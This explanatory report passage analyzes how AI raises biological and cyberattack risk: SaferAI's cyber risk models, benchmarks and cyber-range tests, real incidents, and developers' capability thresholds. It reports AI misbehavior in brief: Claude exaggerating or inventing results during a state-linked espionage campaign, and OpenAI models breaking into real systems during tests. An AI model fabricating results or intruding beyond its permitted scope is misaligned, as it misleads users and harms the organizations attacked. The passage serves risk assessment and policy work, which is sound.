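Hong and colleagues' 2025 laboratory trial supplied the kind of evidence that was missing when Righetti estimated laboratory success. But the 6.6% of the trial's internet group who completed the core tasks should not replace Righetti's 1% for science graduates, because the 1% refers to a complete project rather than separate tasks. The trial's participants also attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, while Righetti assumes that most would-be attackers give up within a few months.

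The trial is more informative about the ten-point gain in the coaching scenario. Models from mid-2025 produced no such gain among beginners, so the scenario did not describe the AI of that time. It is unknown whether it describes current AI, because the imagined trial calls for the best models of early 2026 and no published laboratory trial has tested models that recent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, after learning the 2025 results, the panel of 77 expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. But forecasters had also expected slow progress on the virology test, and their predictions were off by years.

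The results are also a reason to be careful with experts' estimates of laboratory success. The median virologist on the panel predicted that 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, while the median superforecaster predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters are better judges, but the virologists' knowledge of the subject didn't guarantee a good estimate of how beginners would do.

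These surprises had little effect on the panel's view of the overall risk. Of the 65 members who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They gave a median of 1.3% for a future trial in which half of the AI group succeeded, compared with 0.3% for a success rate of 5%, so a tenfold increase in skill raised their risk estimate about fourfold. Righetti's sevenfold increase is steeper partly because the coaching scenario also assumes more attempts and better-equipped experts.

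Trials don't measure the attempt rate, the chance of escalation or the deaths per epidemic, so none has replaced the estimates of these. The estimate of operational success may need revision because screening rules have changed since 2025. Anthropic's 2026 exercises used different tasks and scales from the planning test, and most participants were trained scientists, so the results can't show whether science graduates would now reach 7 out of 9 on that test.

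The largest gap in the evidence concerns people with biology doctorates, who account for most of the baseline. No laboratory trial supports the assumption that AI would double their laboratory success. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which Righetti wrote after the 2025 trial, recommends piloting studies of uplift among experts now, because they will be much harder to design and run than studies of beginners. It adds that nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

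## Published estimates and tests for cyberattacks

Nearly every step of a cyberattack takes place on a computer, so a language model that can operate a computer may be able to carry out those steps itself. A model can give advice on a biological attack, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Hands-on skill and access to materials, which limit how much AI can add in biology, matter much less in cyberattacks.

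Testing is also easier because evaluators can build an imitation company network, let a model attack it from start to finish, and repeat the exercise a dozen times without harming anyone.

Some factors still lie mostly outside the model. An attacker needs a motive, a way to profit from the break-in, and a target whose defenders don't react in time. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The number of attempts is therefore harder to hold fixed than in biology, because a criminal who saves time on one attack can start the next one sooner.

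### Nine attack scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI published nine risk models of cyberattacks, using the six-step method and Bayesian networks described earlier. The scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. The seven in between are data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload a service, ransomware attacks on small and on large companies, and sabotage of small and of large infrastructure sites. Ransomware locks up a victim's data so the attacker can demand payment. Each model multiplies the four factors of the risk equation, which are the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success.

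SaferAI allows AI to change all four main factors, so none is model-independent. It holds defenses fixed, because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would, and assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the model. It left out a factor for the chance of getting past a model's safeguards because determined attackers could still get around most of them.

The baseline is a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task in the study. Most of the baseline statistics cover the two or three years before the study. SaferAI notes that even in May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the study's two benchmarks. Still, if some attackers in those statistics were already benefiting from AI, the baseline is slightly too high and the estimated uplift slightly too low.

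Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. SaferAI chose these two benchmarks from more than 20, partly because software can grade the answers. Neither tests how well a model deceives people, yet the scenario with the largest uplift from the AI of late 2025 was phishing, which depends on deception. The estimates for that scenario therefore rest on a guess about how skill at hacking relates to skill at writing convincing messages.

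SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, which account for most of the published uplift figures, SaferAI used experts simulated by a language model. One human expert checked the simulated experts' answers for implausible values.

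### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

SaferAI compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best available in late 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical model that solves both benchmarks completely.

With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven scenarios and fell in two (espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies). It was generally higher still with the hypothetical model. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than beginners.

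The chance of success also rose in seven scenarios, but not the same seven. In ransomware attacks on large companies, AI made success more likely, but the total fell because the simulated experts expected smaller ransoms. In data theft, the chance of success did not improve, but the number of attacks increased enough to raise the total. Testing success rates alone would have been misleading about the total in both cases.

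SaferAI also looked for signs that AI would let attackers move on to larger, better-defended victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where the increase in attackers was mainly among those targeting small companies. For infrastructure, the number of attackers increased more for large sites, but the number of successful attacks increased more for small ones.

The human experts' answers suggested that AI can change which steps of an attack are the biggest obstacles. Without AI, getting higher permissions on a computer was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other computers. With the AI of late 2025, spreading was the bigger obstacle. A defender who had only made it harder to get higher permissions might need to reconsider that approach.

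### Dividing the increase among the factors

SaferAI used Shapley values to work out how much each factor contributed. This method from game theory divides a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add on joining the team, taken over every possible joining order.

Because the factors multiply, the order in which they change affects how much of the increase in losses each one accounts for. If bicycle thieves cause losses of $10,000 a year at a station, and a new tool doubles their attempts and triples their success rate, the annual loss rises to $60,000. If the attempts change first, they add $10,000 and the success rate adds $40,000. If the success rate changes first, it adds $20,000 and the attempts add $30,000. Averaging the two orders attributes $20,000 of the increase to the attempts and $30,000 to the success rate.

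SaferAI avoided this dependence on order by working with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each factor's Shapley value then reduces to the logarithm of its own gain. To compare scenarios, SaferAI expressed these values as shares:

share of factor i = ln(U_i / B_i) / Σ |ln(U_j / B_j)|

Here B is a factor's average value in the baseline, U is its average value with AI, and Σ means the sum over all factors. In the bicycle example, the doubling of attempts has a share of ln 2 / (ln 2 + ln 3), or 39%, and the share for the tripling of the success rate is 61%. A factor that falls has a negative share. The vertical bars remove the minus signs from the denominator, so the sizes of the shares add up to 100%.

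No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. A factor that accounted for most of the change in one scenario could be unimportant or negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more frequent attacks would attract police attention and that attackers lacked the infrastructure to carry them out.

These shares don't measure the size of the total change, so a factor can have a 90% share of a tiny increase. A factor that AI doesn't change gets a share of zero, even if the damage depends heavily on it.

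### Why some estimates fell

AI could make an attacker less effective. The simulated experts lowered the estimates for espionage partly because, they argued, the tools of late 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also acknowledged that a highly capable group could stop using a tool that got in its way.

SaferAI suspects that the way the simulated experts described uncertainty also contributed. Many baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of a very high value, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowers the average even if the most likely value goes up.

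Suppose an attack most likely costs its victim $2 million, but could cost anywhere from $1 million to $21 million. The PERT formula from the section on fault trees gives an average of (1 + 4 × 2 + 21) / 6, or $5 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely cost to $2.5 million but gives a range of $1 million to $4 million, the average falls to $2.5 million. The estimated damage falls by half, even though the expert seems to think that AI makes attacks more harmful.

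In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell in this way. The two overall decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI was making those attacks less dangerous. The same problem could also have shrunk some of the seven increases.

### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI could compare simulated experts with human experts on only one scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step would succeed were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The humans also estimated a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large.

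A gap that large can arise from large disagreements about only some of the factors. If one group's estimates of two factors are each 70% lower than the other's, the product of its two estimates is 9% (0.3 × 0.3) of the other group's.

A few very high answers can also dominate an average. If eight of nine experts expect damage to double and the ninth expects it to rise a hundredfold, the average is a nearly 13-fold increase. The human experts' distribution had a similarly long upper tail, and its average was above the range that contained the middle half of the results.

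Comparing the two groups' estimates can't show whether the simulated experts were too cautious or the human experts too alarmed. Both groups made mistakes. One human expert gave an estimate far below the baseline, apparently without taking it into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones.

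SaferAI calls its totals illustrative and advises against using them directly for decisions. For now, the models' structure is more useful than the totals because it shows which estimates a critic would need to replace.

### What an attack costs

Another approach is to measure how much AI lowers the cost of an attack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to require a lot of time or expertise. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, just as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. They chose seven types of attack for the basket after analyzing more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks.

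The researchers asked ten security experts at Google what a Google colleague of average skill would need to reproduce 13 major attacks from 2010 or later without AI. The researchers then converted days of work into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and applied their 10% rule to find the bottlenecks.

Preparing the tools for the attack took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases. Gathering information about the target took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. But a few cases can distort such averages. The final stage, in which attackers do what they broke in to do, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 if the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020 is excluded.

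Cost estimates can show an effect of AI that success rates don't. If AI halves the cost of an attack without making it more likely to succeed, a criminal group with the same budget can make twice as many attempts. As with probabilities, the gain from improving a single stage is limited. If one stage takes a third of the budget and AI makes it free, the group can make only 1.5 times as many attempts, because it still has to pay for the other stages.

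Attackers don't always fail at the expensive stages. A group might spend months preparing and then fail because one employee reports a suspicious message. A defender would need to know both where attackers spend their money and where they fail.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection (40%) and worst at exploiting software flaws (6.25%), the skill evaluators focus on most. The researchers concluded that the AI of the time could make attackers faster and let them operate on a larger scale, but would not give them fundamentally new abilities.

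In SaferAI's models, greater speed would mainly increase the number of attempts per attacker, which was not the largest factor in any of them. But the DeepMind researchers and the NCSC both expected AI to contribute mainly speed and scale. SaferAI's reliance on simulated experts may explain the disagreement, though none of the three based its view on a count of attacks with and without AI.

### What benchmarks leave out

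Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue against treating a high benchmark score as evidence of high risk. They say benchmarks measure only "model-dependent factors", while harm also depends on whether attackers adopt the model and what they do with it. They expect adoption to depend on whether AI saves attackers money, lets them reach more victims, is easy to use and helps them get past defenses.

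These considerations are not model-independent in the sense used here, because a better model may well be cheaper and easier to use. The objection is that benchmarks don't measure them.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in complaints in 2023, although language models could clearly write good phishing emails by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An industry count of attacks rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, apparently because a service that gave away free web addresses had closed. If so, free web addresses mattered more to the attackers than good writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

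The security researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste less time on everyone else. If he is right, a benchmark that rewards convincing writing would measure the wrong skill.

The researchers wrote their own test of 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. Three leading models of 2024 answered at least 90% of them, but only a third to a little over half of the answers were correct. The researchers judged the risk moderate because such help speeds up familiar work but is of little use to a complete beginner.

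That judgment was reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions, but it doesn't apply to a model that can complete an attack by itself, because the user no longer needs to understand each step. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that automation could change their conclusion. They also considered the counterargument that evaluators should test widely, as an early warning, because nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous. This counterargument seems stronger now than in early 2025, since OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems during a test.

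### Tests on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which evaluators can watch a model attempt a whole attack. It avoids one weakness of puzzles, because the model has to connect the steps itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to AISI, the model completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Scoring it by the share of steps completed would have given 69%, more than twice its 30% success rate.

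AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, and AISI put the median cost at $168. At the salary the DeepMind researchers used, $168 pays for roughly 40 minutes of a specialist's time. This comparison excludes any other costs of a real attack.

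The test held several things fixed, and each leaves a different question open.

| Condition of the test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| No active defenders | Whether a security team would notice the attack and stop it in time |
| Safeguards switched off | How much of this ability an ordinary user could get from the public version |
| Extra starting access, because of a setup error | How often the models would succeed from the intended starting point |
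| A single simulated network | How much the success rate varies among real organizations |

The test estimates one conditional probability in the risk equation, the chance of success given an unrestricted model, a head start and no opposition. All 12 runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% on this network. More runs would narrow that range but would not measure the success rate on other networks.

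The lack of defenders in these tests may matter most. AISI noted that its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. Under those conditions, attackers gain nothing by avoiding detection. In practice, an alert security team might have plenty of time to respond to a five-hour attack, but an overnight attack might finish before anyone arrives in the morning.

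Real targets can also be easier to attack than the test. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods. The Zero Energy results could therefore overstate the danger to a well-guarded company and understate it for a careless one.

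Other tests also show rapid improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. These results would be difficult to enter into SaferAI's models, which rank tasks by difficulty.

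Any published estimate can also become outdated quickly because models are improving fast, and what SaferAI called the state of the art is now more than a year old. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI tracks the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year, and later models exceeded even that trend.

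Access conditions may change almost as quickly. Testing in 2025 put open-weight models six to ten months behind the leading closed ones, and AISI later found a smaller gap. AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly. If they do, the safeguards on a closed model will keep a given ability away from attackers for only months.

### Defenders

Software companies can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Martin (November 2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws.

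Part of the reason may be that faster repairs offset faster discovery of flaws. The average number of flaws available to attackers at any time is the rate at which they find flaws multiplied by how long each flaw stays usable. If AI doubles the rate of discovery and faster repairs halve the time each flaw stays usable, the average stays the same, but an analyst who accounted only for the attackers' improvement would predict that it doubles.

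It may also be too early to see the effect, or some of the attacks may have gone unnoticed. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in the same month of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. He was concerned that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a much larger scale, not that AI had led to new kinds of attack.

Finding a flaw protects no one until the organizations that use the software install the fix. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. His argument supports SaferAI's assumption that attackers adopt AI faster, but it doesn't justify assuming that defenses don't change at all. Organizations install fixes at very different speeds, so estimates probably need different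 values for a large hosting company and a small water utility.

### Two attacks that involved AI

Two other real attacks raise the same question as the PHP break-ins, which is how much the AI tools helped.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations by a group it linked to the Chinese state. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company estimated that its model Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers got into a small number of their targets.

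The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, not the uplift it provided. The group might have got the same results without Claude, since a state-backed group could presumably have assigned more people instead. To calculate the uplift, an analyst would need to know how many of the targets the group would have attacked without Claude, and how many it would have got into. If staff time was the main limit, AI may have increased the number of targets more than the chance of success against each one.

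Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up results, so the attackers had to check its work. The simulated experts expected this kind of difficulty in SaferAI's espionage scenario. But the attackers kept using Claude until Anthropic shut down their accounts, which suggests that they found its help worth the extra work.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 is even harder to classify. The hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). They prepared for months and hijacked an AI tool, according to a Futurism report from the same month on Binance's own investigation.

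The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new element of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence of how capable the attackers' own models were. AI increased the risk because Binance had adopted it, and SaferAI's models, which hold defenses fixed, have no factor for that.

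An incident database that recorded only whether AI was involved would count both attacks the same way. It would also attribute the whole $6.3 billion to AI, although nobody knows whether the thieves would have found another way in.

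## What the decomposition implies for capability thresholds

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how many people will try to misuse it, or how often suppliers and security teams will stop them. Most leading developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability that would worry them, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. Because the harm also depends on factors outside the model, a threshold that suits one set of circumstances may be too strict or too lenient in another.

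### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, gives the example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold for the same danger might be the system's ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.

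Risk thresholds are common in older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per year of plant operation, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like these and require companies to make any risk in between "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, a company adds safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

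Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds. With risk thresholds, a company can state its biological and cyber risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, and notice if it is accepting far more of one than the other. Because it sets the threshold in advance, it also can't wait to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But a company that has to stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate, and AI risk estimates are so unreliable that outsiders would struggle to refute it.

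They therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would choose a risk threshold, use a risk model to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that threshold, and set its capability threshold there. It would then mainly test for the capability. In 2024, they found that developers seemed to ask whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe but not how likely this was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defenses.

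The amount of computing used to train a model is even easier to measure than the model's abilities, but it is a weaker indicator of harm. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues think such thresholds are useful as a first filter but should not decide whether a company may release a model.

### How developers word their thresholds

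OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. The Google DeepMind and Meta entries in the table below follow a comparison of cyber thresholds in Jackson and colleagues' January 2026 white paper.

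| Threshold | What crosses it | Comparison or conditions in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Uplift to novices with basic relevant training who want to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Uplift to experts developing a dangerous new threat, or the skill to complete the whole process without people | For the skill, a model connected to tools and equipment |
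| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, for weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Covers obtaining and using a weapon as well as making it |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replacing scarce specialists on a well-funded team, for harm at least comparable to COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High, cyber | The skill to automate attacks or the discovery and use of flaws, removing limits on scale | "Reasonably hardened" targets |
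| OpenAI Critical, cyber | The skill to find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems, or to carry out new kinds of attack, with almost no human direction | "Hardened" targets |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None stated, but expected harm depends on attackers and defenders |
| Meta, cyber | Outcomes such as automated attacks on protected networks or large-scale fraud | The scenario chosen |

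Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of the policy described a worrying level of cyber ability but assigned it no safety level. Jackson and colleagues note that a separate Anthropic compliance document sets out tiers of cyber risk. Amazon and Microsoft define their cyber thresholds in terms of uplift to attackers of low or moderate skill. At the time of the comparison, xAI relied on a policy of refusing harmful requests, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not specified a threshold.

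A threshold defined by a skill is the easiest to test, because evaluators need only the model and a set of tasks. Evaluators testing for uplift also need a comparison group and must decide who the attacker is. A threshold defined by an outcome, such as large-scale fraud, is closest to what people care about, but the outcome also depends on victims and banks, so no test of the model alone can show whether the threshold has been crossed.

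A threshold's wording also determines which outside changes affect it. If software companies use AI to repair their products, "hardened" targets become harder to break into, and a model needs more skill to meet OpenAI's cyber thresholds even if nobody edits them. OpenAI's biology threshold compares models with the tools available in 2021, so the measured uplift keeps growing as models improve, even if a new model adds little to what attackers can already use.

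OpenAI associates its High biology threshold with a significantly higher likelihood and frequency of attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. Helping novices would have this effect only if enough of them wanted to attack, could get materials and avoided being stopped. The threshold contains no figures for any of these conditions. OpenAI did consider such obstacles when it explained why it was no longer tracking nuclear weapons as closely. It mentioned physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, and the difficulty of studying the subject without classified information.

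### The argument for conditional thresholds

The case for stating the assumptions behind a threshold has four steps:

1. An attack causes harm only if somebody attempts it and every necessary step succeeds.
2. A capability test provides evidence about only some of these factors.
3. The same test score can therefore go with different levels of risk, depending on the other factors.
4. So a developer should state what a threshold assumes about the other factors, and revise the threshold when they change.

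The arithmetic is the risk equation turned around:

highest tolerable chance of success at the tested step = risk limit ÷ (attempts × chance of passing the other steps × harm per success)

Suppose a station manager will tolerate $15,000 of bicycle theft a year. Thieves make 200 attempts a year, with a 0.5 chance of finding an unattended bicycle and a 0.5 chance of riding away, and they take $500 each time they succeed. The highest tolerable chance of cutting a lock is then 15,000 ÷ (200 × 0.25 × 500), or 0.6. A bolt cutter that works 40% of the time is below this threshold, and one that works 80% of the time is above it.

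The answer can change even when the tools stay the same. If the station hires a guard who halves the chance of riding away, it becomes 1.2. No probability can exceed one, so even a perfect bolt cutter would keep losses within the limit. If the number of attempts instead doubles to 400, the answer falls to 0.3, and the ordinary bolt cutter is already too dangerous.

Every necessary step within any one pathway must succeed, but a model can change which steps are necessary. An attacker who once had to recruit a skilled programmer may not need one if a model can do the work. There may also be several pathways. If the manager allows $15,000 of losses from cut locks and another $15,000 from unbolted racks, the total can reach twice the intended limit. A developer therefore needs to review its list of pathways as well as the numbers attached to them.

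How much a test leaves out varies by field. An exercise on a simulated network covers most of the technical steps of a cyberattack, though usually no one is defending the network. OpenAI's biology tests cover knowledge of each stage of making a weapon, including how to obtain what it requires, but a model's ability to answer these questions doesn't ensure that a supplier will approve an order. What crossing a threshold implies about risk therefore depends more on untested conditions in biology than in cybersecurity.

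Published estimates support the claim that the same level of ability can carry different risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts expected safeguards and DNA screening to remove most of the added risk even if laboratory skill stayed the same. Righetti's estimate of $100 billion in yearly harm from AI coaching depends partly on an assumed rise in attempts. These estimates are judgments, but under the equation, risk can differ at the same level of ability whatever numbers are used.

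It may be reasonable to hold factors outside the model fixed for the few months between one release and the next, because abilities can change faster than institutions. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. By contrast, the American rules on DNA screening announced in November 2026 will take almost a year to come fully into effect. Holding these factors fixed is less reasonable for a threshold that stays in force for years, or in cybersecurity, where conditions can change within days, as the attacks on PHP showed.

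### Unknown base rates and false precision

The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows most of the numbers on the right-hand side of the formula. Righetti's ranges for the rate of attempted biological attacks span a factor of about 100. If the manager knew only that thieves would make between 20 and 2,000 attempts, the highest tolerable chance of cutting a lock could be as low as 0.06, or the manager might not need a limit. Announcing a threshold of 0.6 would then give a false impression of precision.

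But a threshold set without stating a number of attempts still assumes one. A manager who bans bolt cutters that work more than 60% of the time, and who considers $15,000 the most the station can afford to lose, is in effect assuming 200 attempts a year. If the manager states that assumption, somebody who has seen the police records can object to it.

A developer can also know that a factor has changed without knowing its level. If attempts double, the highest tolerable chance of success halves, whether there were 20 attempts before or 200. The developer can therefore have good reason to tighten a threshold even if it could never have calculated the original one. Some relevant changes are easy to observe, such as a new screening law or the public release of a similar model's weights, but a change in how many people secretly want to cause an epidemic is not.

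Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, so that developers know when they are approaching one. Koessler and colleagues are more cautious and want risk estimates to inform a decision without determining it. These positions are compatible if the developer publishes a range and explains what else it considered. A range from negligible to catastrophic isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, but it shows which factor most needs better evidence.

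### Fixed triggers and revision

A fixed rule is useful because it is simple. Anybody can check whether a company followed it, and the company has less room to rationalize releasing a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

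Applying such a rule required judgment. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but someone had to decide how far was sufficient. A model past a threshold needed a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. OpenAI's rules leave similar gaps. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the company for specifying little about its tests or about how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

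Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard if other companies don't. Its main reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It also says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

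Instead of the fixed trigger, Anthropic uses a Risk Report, published every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, its board and an independent trust must both approve the report. A Risk Report comes closer to estimating harm than a list of abilities does, but it is harder for outsiders to enforce because, as Anthropic acknowledges, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

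Slow revision is a problem for any threshold that depends on outside conditions. A company might know that its assumptions are out of date and still take a year to agree on new ones. Revision can also be quick. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May update changed the threshold for new weapons. But a company that can revise its thresholds every month may also be able to change one just before it becomes inconvenient.

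A company can keep most of the simplicity of a fixed trigger by attaching a short list of assumptions to it. The station manager might ban cutters that open more than 60% of locks, assuming about 200 attempts a year and no guard, and promise to review the ban if either changes. The ban would stay in force until the review is complete. It would be sensible to require more evidence for loosening the rule than for tightening it, because the company benefits from loosening it and other people bear the harm if that decision is wrong.

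Such a list could follow CSIS, which recommends that evaluators name the harmful outcome, the attacker and the attacker's existing resources, the bottleneck that the model weakens, the resulting change in things like speed or scale, the remaining human and physical obstacles, and any benefit to defenders. None of these requires a precise probability. CSIS also recommends repeating tests regularly and after significant changes in a model's performance. The same reasoning suggests repeating the assessment after a significant change in the obstacles, even if the model is the same.

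### Decisions made under doubt

Developers have often been unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and in several cases they added safeguards anyway. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them. In June, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology. In July, also as a precaution, it gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer. By December, Axios reports, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

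In these cases, the developer acted once it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, so the working threshold was lower than the written one. Whether this is wise depends on the expected loss and on what it takes to prevent it. Suppose the station manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a new bolt cutter would add $10,000 to yearly losses, and a guard who would prevent the whole increase costs $2,000. The expected saving is $3,000, so the guard is worth hiring. At a 10% chance, the expected saving is only $1,000, so the guard is not worth hiring. The decision therefore depends on both the probability that the cutter would increase losses and the size of the increase, which depends on how many thieves there are.

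OpenAI faced a higher-stakes version of this decision with the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

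Some training had already stopped because of the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved other OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer delay to the largest planned run. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. Precautions this burdensome give a company an incentive to decide that a model is below the threshold.

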